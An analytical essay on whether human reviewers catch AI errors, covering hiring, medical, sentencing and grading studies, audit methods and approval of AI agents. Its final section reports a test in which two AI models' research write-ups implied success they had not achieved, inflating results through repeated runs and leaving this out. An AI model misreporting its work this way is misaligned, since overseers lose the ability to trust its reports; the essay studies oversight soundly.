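The most direct test of whether better AI makes reviewers less careful comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that required strong maths. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each person was at maths. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Dell'Acqua told these recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was and had them practise with it on eight applications, learning after each one whether their decision was right.

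The table shows the averages for recruiters without AI, and estimates for the other groups based on how much they differed from them.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| 100% | 19 | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, while the better one did not clearly reduce it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

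Despite the extra effort, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85%-accurate AI would have done far better without the recruiters. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations it made and ended up about 11 points less accurate than the AI, which implies that about 18 of the 26 overrides were wrong and 8 were right. These recruiters paid less attention than those with the weaker AI, but most of the harm came from overriding the AI too often.

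The same arithmetic gives a catch rate of about 52% and a false override rate of about 22% with the better AI, compared with about 95% and 31% with the weaker one. Recruiters who were 72% accurate on their own probably didn't catch 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes, so these figures are rough. But if both rates were lower with the better AI, recruiters using it were more willing to accept its recommendations. Its remaining mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

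Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which checking costs something but guarantees the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1, checking costs *C*, and *p* is the chance that a candidate is good given the AI's signal, then checking is worthwhile only when

1 − *C* > max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

When the effort of checking is set at 0.1, a recruiter accepts the AI's answer whenever it is more than 90% likely to be right. A more precise AI passes that threshold more often, so the recruiter checks less and misses mistakes that checking would have caught. The combined accuracy of the recruiter and the AI can therefore fall as the AI improves, before rising again as the AI approaches perfection.

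This result depends on checking being better than accepting the AI's answer. Dell'Acqua expects the tension to remain when checking is imperfect, which is right as long as that condition still holds. But with the 85% AI, the recruiters' interventions made decisions worse on average. The model is a much better fit for a reviewer who can find the right answer with enough effort, such as a teacher adding up marks for a set of sums, than for one who has to guess someone's maths ability from a CV.

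Collins also doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in effort. The instructions varied in wording as well as in numbers. For example, they said the weaker AI performed "well" and the better one "very well". Nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the figures, the praise or their own practice with the tool.

The recruiters worked for only about an hour, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens over months. The extra time that recruiters with the weaker AI spent on each application fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to about 8 in the second, but their accuracy advantage over recruiters without AI barely changed. They seem more likely to have learned to work faster than to have stopped checking, so a fall in approval times alone does not prove complacency.

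### Time pressure, experience and skill

In a driving simulator, people supervising a partly automated car got worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive. If reviewers tire in the same way, an average catch rate for the whole day will hide a weak last hour.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure, rather than tiredness, in their pathology experiment. The specialists made half of their estimates of the share of tumour cells under a ten-second countdown. As the first section described, they wrongly switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, the minimum share for one kind of DNA test, in about 7% of assisted estimates.

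The countdown did not change how often they switched wrongly, which was 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without it. But the wrong switches seemed to be worse with the countdown, when these estimates were 28 percentage points from the true figure on average, compared with 19 points without it. This difference could be chance, because there were only 19 cases on each side and the spread was wide.

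The full set of assisted estimates gives better evidence that haste increases deference. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), specialists averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The extra deference may have been sensible, because the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. An agency that sets tight targets may therefore see more deference and still get better decisions than it would from hurried staff without AI.

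A countdown also differs from a workload target. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a fixed limit. A caseworker with a daily quota can save time on easy files and spend it on hard ones, which a ten-second per-case limit does not allow.

The more experienced specialists relied less on the AI. The estimates imply that those with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower on the scale than those with less than five, though the less experienced group had only two people. The experience measured was in pathology rather than in using the AI, so this does not show that people defer less as they get used to a tool. It does suggest that reviewers who know the work well are more willing to stick to their own view, and that losing skill could therefore increase deference.

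It is much less clear whether signoff causes such a loss of skill. Dell'Acqua cites Beane's research on robotic surgery training as evidence that people can lose skill when they delegate too much. But surgeons need manual skills that credit officers do not, and a reviewer who reads every file may keep more of their skill than someone who has handed over the whole task.

None of the grading, hiring, credit or benefits studies in the earlier sections tested how well reviewers worked without the software after months of using it. A school could test this by having teachers mark a set of essays unaided before it adopts the software and a similar set a year later. It would need to compare them with teachers who had kept marking by hand, because a new syllabus or harder essays could also lower accuracy. If only the teachers with the software got worse, skill loss would be the likely reason. If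 they marked as well as before unaided but missed errors during signoff, complacency or lack of time would more likely explain the missed errors.

### Judges who used risk scores less over time

Reviewers do not always defer more as they get used to a tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia judges used a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes. The state introduced the score across its courts in the early 2000s. If a score was below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended a punishment other than jail or prison, but the judge chose the sentence.

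Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's influence by comparing defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, so a difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison of sentence lengths for successive two-year periods. The jump was largest in the first two years and had shrunk a year later. In most later periods, they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges spared jail or prison also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

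The comparison at the cut-off is the stronger evidence. If judges had become harsher with everyone, they would have spared a smaller share of people even if they valued the score as much as ever, but that change should affect people on both sides of the cut-off about equally. The later estimates are noisy, so the score may still have had some influence.

The decline may have occurred because the tool was new at first and training sessions reminded judges to use it, or because judges tried it and found it unhelpful. They would have had some reason to, because the score explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended among people who avoided jail or prison. Judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score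 and recommended sentence, although young people reoffend more.

Some judges never start to defer. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. Complacency is not the main concern in such a court, because judges are not relying on the tool.

Seeing a machine make a mistake can also reduce deference quickly. Dell'Acqua cites 2015 research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them err. If reviewers reacted the same way, overrides would jump after a conspicuous error. The jump would be algorithm aversion if reviewers overrode right scores as readily as wrong ones, but a sign of reduced complacency if they mainly caught more of the wrong ones.

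Deference is probably less likely to grow in sentencing than in most other settings where people sign off on scores. Judges are used to deciding for themselves, and the Virginia score only supplemented guidelines they already had. A recruiter with a thousand applications depends much more on software to get through them. The Virginia results show that deference does not always grow, but they are weak evidence that recruiters or caseworkers would also come to rely less on their tools.

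### Telling growing deference from justified trust

Of the studies in this section, only Dell'Acqua's involved grading, hiring, credit or benefits, and it lasted about an hour. The others come from aviation research, medicine and the courts, and only the Virginia study followed the use of a tool for years. It is plausible that teachers, recruiters, credit officers and caseworkers defer more over time, but these studies do not establish it.

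Even a clear fall in overrides would not prove that reviewers defer more, because they should make fewer changes when software improves. The example below shows 10,000 scores in an agency's first year with a tool and in two versions of its third year. The software has become more accurate in one version, while in the other it is no better but reviewers check less.

| | First year | Third year, better software | Third year, less checking |
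|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the software | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 700 | 210 | 210 |
| Right scores made wrong | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| Errors after signoff | 600 | 180 | 880 |

In both versions of the third year, the override rate has dropped to 3%, and an audit of the overrides would find that 70% were right. To tell the two versions apart, the agency would have to run a yearly blind audit, like the one described in the first section, that includes scores reviewers approved.

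The catch rate could still fall if an update removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, because equally careful reviewers would then catch a smaller share. To rule this out, the agency could plant errors of the same kind and difficulty each year, much as Evans and colleagues inserted known cancers into the radiologists' work. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a planted case was unusual. The agency would have to stop planted errors from taking effect and keep them rare enough that staff did not start looking for them.

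The agency would also need to plant many errors. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the agency would need about 350 planted errors each year. A large benefits agency could plant that many, but a single school could not, so schools would have to pool their results.

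To find out whether reviewers defer more over time, the agency should follow the same reviewers throughout. The Michigan economics course could not show whether deference grew, because different assistants used the AI for each assignment. Comparing new staff with long-serving staff is not enough either, because people who dislike the software may leave, and those who stay may have trusted it more from the start.

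Records of each reviewer's start date, the time of each decision, software updates and changes in targets would help identify the cause of a decline. If everyone's catch rate falls in the month a new quota begins, the quota is the likely cause. If reviewers who joined two years ago catch a smaller share of planted errors than when they started, but new reviewers with the same quota match that earlier rate, complacency or skill loss is more likely. Testing reviewers without the software can help distinguish between those two.

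## Review procedures that catch more errors

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors can change what the reviewers see, when they see it, what they know about the software and which cases they get. More suspicious reviewers catch more errors but also override more correct scores, so a good test of a remedy measures both effects.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

In judgment-first review, the reviewer enters a mark, then sees the software's mark and decides whether to change their own. The software's mark can't influence the reviewer's first mark because the reviewer hasn't seen it yet. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation program that requires this order. Once reviewers finish their own evaluation, the program shows it side by side with the AI's, along with the AI's evidence for each criterion.

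Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still be swayed by it. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists sometimes recorded a right answer and then replaced it with the AI's wrong one. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 of the 227 radiologists read fifty patients' X-rays alone and then read the same fifty with an AI's predictions. Across all 227 radiologists, the predictions brought no average improvement. Neither experiment was designed to compare this procedure with an ordinary signoff, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

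The main drawback of judgment-first review is the time it takes. If a teacher needs ten minutes to mark an essay but two to approve a mark, reviewing 10,000 essays this way takes about 1,670 hours instead of 330. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people practised overseeing an AI grader. Most participants began by marking every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They then proposed concentrating on borderline fails, unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks. That would save a lot of time, but reviewers would miss errors in ordinary-looking essays, such as a 5 that should have been an 8.

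### Sending disagreements to a third person

In blind second scoring, the number of cases that go to a third person depends on how far apart the organisation allows the two marks to be.

Suppose a teacher and a program each mark 10,000 essays out of 10. Each gives the fair mark 60% of the time, is one point off 30% of the time and two points off 10% of the time, and is equally likely to err high or low. The program's mark stands unless the two marks differ enough to trigger a third reading. If the teacher's errors are unrelated to the program's, the results are as follows.

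| Gap that triggers a third reading | Essays sent to a third reader | Program's two-point errors among them (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or more | 5,900 | 950 |
| 2 points or more | 2,000 | 800 |
| 3 points or more | 350 | 200 |
| 4 points | 50 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from two points to three saves 1,650 readings but lets through another 600 of the program's worst errors. The teacher still has to read all 10,000 essays, so a two-point threshold requires 12,000 human readings in total.

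These figures are too optimistic if the teacher and the program make the same mistakes. Suppose 400 of the program's two-point errors are on fluent essays that don't answer the question, and the teacher also overrates those essays by two points. None of the 400 reaches a third reader, so the number of two-point errors sent to one falls from 800 to 480. The share of essays on which the two marks are less than two points apart rises from 80% to 83%, so agreement improves even though more errors go undetected.

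Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists and AI tend to make some of the same mistakes. When patients were healthy, radiologists were more likely to suspect disease if the AI also wrongly predicted it. They had not seen the AI's prediction, but both had used the same X-ray. A second scorer is therefore most useful when they have different evidence from the first, or at least tend to make different mistakes.

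A school that cannot afford blind scoring could send only the overrides to a second person. The reviewer in the first section corrected 200 of the software's 500 errors but spoiled 285 right scores, which left 585 errors. If a colleague sees both scores in each of the 485 overrides, without knowing which is the software's, and picks the right one 80% of the time, 160 good overrides and 57 bad ones remain. That leaves 397 errors, including the 300 that the first reviewer approved and the colleague never saw. This procedure leaves fewer errors than the software alone as long as the colleague is right more than 59% of the time.

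### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

A reviewer who can see why the software gave a score might be able to tell when the reason is bad. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real applications to a health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

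Evaluators agreed with the AI 54% of the time when they could not see its recommendation, 73% when they could and 75% when they also saw the rationale. Adding the rationale made little difference overall, but a larger one for some criteria. MIT Solve staff consider three of the criteria factual, such as whether a prototype exists, and two matters of judgment, such as whether the application deserves an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often evaluators passed an application, depending on the AI's recommendation.

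| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The rationale made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgment. An evaluator can look for a prototype in the application, but has no similar way to check a claim that the work is not good enough. The experts were swayed about as much as the students and other non-experts.

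More agreement with the AI improves decisions only when the AI is right. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues compared evaluators' choices with outside judges' quality ratings. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation picked better applications than those who also saw its rationale or those who worked without AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a later version of the research, in which rationales led evaluators to reject more applications that an expert panel would have advanced.

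The evaluators had a countdown of two and a half minutes per application, which left little time to check a rationale of about 200 words. The researchers had also made the AI strict, and it rejected 28 of the 48 applications. With more time or a more lenient AI, the rationales might have done less harm. In later interviews, several evaluators suggested letting people form an opinion before they see the AI's.

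Persuasive text can have the same effect in other tasks. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that, compared with a bare prediction, it made people rely more on an AI but did not make them more accurate. Explanations can also make people doubt an AI's predictions without helping them spot its errors. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often, but no more accurately, when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words related to the job.

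Explanations helped the loan evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study, perhaps because they could compare a short list of factors with a file they already knew how to read. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, they tend to accept the AI's answer.

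Reviewers may catch more errors if an automated grader shows its sources instead of explaining its score. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) discusses research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An automated essay grader could therefore point to the sentence that earned or lost a mark, as FeedbackWriter did in Michigan, instead of writing a paragraph about the essay's lack of depth.

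Explanations may also help reviewers in ways that accuracy does not measure. DHInsights reported in August 2026 on a study in which a language model's explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. That could be useful in a signoff if reviewers can pass on the cases they are unsure about.

### Training, warnings and accountability

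Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two messages on 93 people, most of them psychology students. In each of two rounds, participants had ten minutes to choose five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an Austrian degree title. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. The rest got only basic instructions.

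The warning made people check more. In the first round, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed applicant information, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants in both rounds, while the group with basic instructions picked 4.10 and then 4.46. The task was easy enough to leave little room for improvement. In the second round, the clear increase was in reading transcripts of a personality questionnaire, but the dashboard's errors were visible only in the pages about the applicants' backgrounds. Yet people who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly. Telling reviewers where the software tends to fail might have helped more than telling them to check everything.

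The reminder about responsibility had no detectable effect on checking or on choices. Participants may already have felt that the experimenters were judging them, so a reminder from a real employer could have more effect.

A short lesson about AI can do harm if it makes people distrust good advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian secondary-school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Before starting, some students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly, while the others read only a general introduction.

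| ChatGPT's answers that students rejected | General introduction | Text on AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 44% | 51% |
| Right answers | 19% | 37% |

Only the increase in rejecting right answers was statistically significant. There were so few students that the text could have raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13. The text seems more likely to have made students suspicious of answers in general than to have improved their judgment.

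Across both groups, students rejected 69 of ChatGPT's wrong answers but found the right one in only 22 of those cases. They also rejected 41 right answers. Overall, they got 43% of the puzzles right, but would have gotten 50% by accepting ChatGPT's answer every time. The study's design exaggerates this gap, because students who rejected an answer could not choose it later, even if they worked it out for themselves.

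Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which brief texts did reduce over-reliance. One text warned specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, rather than describing its limitations in general. Longer training may also work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop for 116 pupils improved their answers in a science task and their judgments of whether the AI was right. Neither study involved professional score reviewers.

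#### Effort, attitudes and pay

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment mentioned in the first section. Online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' carbon emissions. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to enter corrections caught fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Making overrides easier may therefore lead reviewers to catch more errors but also to reject more correct outputs.

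Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. They would not necessarily make better reviewers where errors are rarer, because four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, which favoured sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 8%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic gets 76% of them right and the enthusiast 74%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic gets 84% right and the enthusiast 90%.

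Bonuses for accuracy made little difference. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, which did not improve accuracy. In the radiology experiment, a chance to earn $120 for accuracy did not significantly change the results. A bonus cannot help much if people are already trying and do not know how to spot the errors. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the emissions reporting rules. Training in those rules would probably help more than a bonus or a general warning. Similarly, the implicit association test that Wilson and colleagues gave people before a hiring task may have changed their choices without making them better at resisting a biased AI.

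### Why radiologists gained nothing from a more accurate AI

Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment shows how people go wrong when they combine their own judgment with an AI's. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

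The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

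The correct way to combine two pieces of evidence is easiest to see with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A radiologist who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease puts the odds at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The AI's prediction then changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often sick patients get such a prediction than healthy ones. Agarwal and colleagues' model can be written as

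new odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio)^*b*

where *b* is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. The correct weight is 1. If the likelihood ratio is 6, the new odds should be 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

One of the radiologists' two errors was giving the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. For example, if the AI's result should multiply the odds by 6, raising a probability from 20% to 60%, a radiologist who gives it half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. Underweighting wastes some of the AI's information, but on its own it cannot make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

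The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow that led a radiologist to estimate a 20% risk. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to the radiologist, sick people may get such a prediction only 1.5 times as often as healthy ones. The odds should then rise to 0.25 × 1.5, or a probability of 27%. A radiologist who uses the ratio of 6 counts the shadow twice and, even at half weight, ends up at 38%. If the radiologist orders more tests whenever the risk is above 30%, they would correctly have ordered none without the AI, but now order them unnecessarily.

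Ignoring the overlap can even lead people to revise their judgment in the wrong direction. Most healthy patients get a very low score from the AI, so a middling score looks like mild evidence of disease. But if the X-ray already looks very suspicious to the radiologist, the AI should have given a sick patient a high score, so a middling one is a reason to be less worried. A radiologist who ignores the overlap becomes more worried instead. This may help explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

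Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI.

#### Does this apply to scoring people?

Reviewers are probably most likely to count evidence twice when they look at the same material as the software. A teacher who finds an essay weak and then sees a low machine mark may become too confident, since both may be reacting to the same clumsy opening paragraph. A caseworker who has interviewed the claimant has evidence the software lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history. The two opinions then share less evidence, so combining them is more promising.

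The radiologists' underweighting may not carry over to other reviewers. The radiologists were specialists who gave a probability for each condition, while a recruiter with a thousand applications may accept whatever the software recommends. An organisation would have to measure how its own reviewers respond to the score before deciding which cases they should review without it.

Dividing the cases also requires knowing the correct answers, as in the fact-checking experiment. Schools could get them from panels of examiners, but employers do not know how rejected applicants would have performed.

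An organisation that cannot divide its cases could divide the criteria instead. Lane and colleagues suggest letting a language model filter applications on factual criteria and leaving matters of judgment to people. This has some appeal because people can check facts quickly if an applicant complains. But evaluators working without AI passed 41% of the applications that GPT-4 would have rejected on factual grounds. Someone would have to find out who was right about those applications before MIT Solve adopted such a filter.

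### Checking the reviewers

None of these remedies is certain to work in a particular office, so the organisation has to measure the results. It can do this by planting errors and rescoring a random sample of finished cases.

To plant an error, someone takes a case with a known answer, gives it a wrong machine score and puts it in a reviewer's queue. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct estimates the catch rate. Kupfer and colleagues suggest telling reviewers when they miss one, because experiencing a system's failures seems to affect people more than being warned about them. This could give teachers and caseworkers some of the feedback their work normally lacks. It could also make them too suspicious, so the organisation should monitor the false override rate as well.

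A handful of planted errors is not enough. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors gets ten planted ones, there is about a one in six chance that they will catch four or fewer and look like someone with a catch rate of 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, *c*₁ and *c*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.85 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

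planted errors. For catch rates of 40% and 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 for each reviewer or procedure in the comparison. Testing one reviewer against a fixed target of 60% takes about half as many, or 47. A reviewer who handles 250 cases a week, five of them planted, would reach 47 in about ten weeks and 94 in about nineteen. It is usually more practical to pool reviewers and compare procedures than to rank individuals.

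The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones. At the catch rates in Beck and colleagues' study, an agency that planted only mistyped digits would report that its reviewers caught 82% of errors. If nine in ten of the real errors took an understanding of the rules to spot, and the rest were mistyped digits, reviewers would actually catch about 36%. The agency can find out what kinds of errors the software makes by rescoring finished cases.

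In random blind rescoring, a qualified person scores a random sample of finished cases, including approved ones, without seeing the software's score or the reviewer's. If the software gets 5% of scores wrong and the agency rescores 1,000 cases, the software will have scored about 950 of them correctly, which is enough to estimate a false override rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. But it will have scored only about 50 incorrectly, so an estimated catch rate of 40% could be off by 14 percentage points either way. Random rescoring is therefore the better way to measure the false override rate, but measuring the catch rate takes less work with planted errors.

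The people who rescore also make mistakes. Suppose the software scores 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and the rescorers get 5% of cases wrong. They would dispute about 48 of the correct scores and about 48 of the 50 wrong ones, so about half of the disputed scores would be correct. Another person should settle these disputes before anyone uses them to judge a reviewer.

Both methods take staff time, though much less than having people approve every score, and reviewers may resent planted errors if managers use them to punish individuals. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who find that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as it fails less often. If the software fails once in a thousand cases, a manager can hardly distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. With five planted errors a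 week, the manager could tell them apart within a few months.

A regular report should give the catch rate, the false override rate and the software's own error rate together. Suppose a school's software gets 5% of scores wrong, and training raises its reviewers' catch rate from 40% to 60%. If their false override rate stays at 3%, they still introduce 285 errors in every 10,000 scores but now correct 300 instead of 200, so the signoff goes from harmful to barely useful. If the training also raises the false override rate to 5%, they introduce 475 errors, and the school would do better without the signoff. Green's institutional oversight would require this kind of evidence before an agency adopted a tool, and the agency could keep collecting it while it used the tool.

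## Human approval of more capable AI systems

Some AI systems now write and run code, do research or manage a user's email, and many of them ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. The studies of grading, hiring, credit and benefits did not test this kind of approval, so their results apply only by analogy. The arithmetic of signoff, however, applies directly to any output that is either right or wrong.

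A system that is wrong 1% of the time gives 99 right answers for every wrong one. By the formula in the first section, if a reviewer catches 40% of errors, signoff helps only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 0.4% of right answers, or one in 250, to wrong ones. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment overrode about 22% of the better AI's right recommendations.

Many systems are far from a 1% error rate. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A missed requirement is not the same as a wrong answer, but if a third of a system's outputs were wrong, the same reviewer could spoil up to 20% of the right ones before signoff did more harm than good.

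### Errors that are rare but costly

Counting errors treats a deleted database like a misplaced comma. Let *H* be the harm done by an error that gets through, and *h* the harm done by wrongly rejecting a right output. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, signoff then helps when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer stops 40 of those but also blocks 3% of the harmless actions, or 297. Counting wrongful blocks as errors, the signoff raises the number of errors from 100 to 357. But if a harmful action takes 20 hours to repair and a wrongful block wastes ten minutes, the reviewer saves 800 hours and wastes about 50. Reading each request for one minute takes another 167 hours, which leaves a net saving of about 580 hours. If each request takes five minutes to read, the reading takes 833 hours, and the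 signoff takes more time than it saves.

The time saved also depends on which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful actions are minor and take an hour each to repair, while the other ten are serious and take 191 hours each, which gives the same total of 2,000 hours. A reviewer who catches 40% of each kind still saves 800 hours. One who catches 40 minor errors and no serious ones has the same overall catch rate but saves only 40 hours. An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore report the catch rate for serious errors separately.

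Review takes much less time if the organisation can tell in advance where serious errors may occur. If all ten serious errors are among 500 actions that delete or publish something, reviewing only those actions for five minutes each takes 42 hours. Catching four of the ten errors saves 764 hours.

### How approving code or research differs from approving a mark

A teacher who reviews an automated essay score could have marked the essay without help, but someone who approves an AI's research may be less able than the system and may not know what good work looks like. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, the best model did better than the human experts.

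Experts also disagree about what good research is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had discussed with a colleague and felt highly confident in. It reached an estimated 77% on the 92 pairs in the final test, which included only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart.

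The 77% therefore measures how often researchers agree on fairly clear cases, not how often they pick the proposal that would lead to better research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. If those choices are right, people would still improve on the model. But if a later model were right 85% of the time and a researcher 77%, a researcher who overrode the model at every disagreement would raise the error rate from 15% to 23%. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the study reviewed a model's choices.

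#### When the evidence is the system's own report

People who review an AI system's research often depend on the system's own account of what it did. In a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a technique for training AI. The researchers compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, but both models' write-ups implied success.

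The models inflated their results partly by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Suppose luck makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. Even if a technique is useless, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the techniques as more original than they were.

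Epoch's researchers discovered this because they examined the models' recorded reasoning and had a human result for comparison. A reviewer with only the write-up would have had much less evidence, because the write-up misled mostly by leaving things out. That reviewer would be in a similar position to someone who approves an essay's mark after reading the software's summary instead of the essay.

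Reviewers can judge AI work better when they have done the same work themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents worked on two questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. Those researchers judged the agents' work and rejected both results. Few organisations can find reviewers who already know the answer, and those that can would have little need for the AI.

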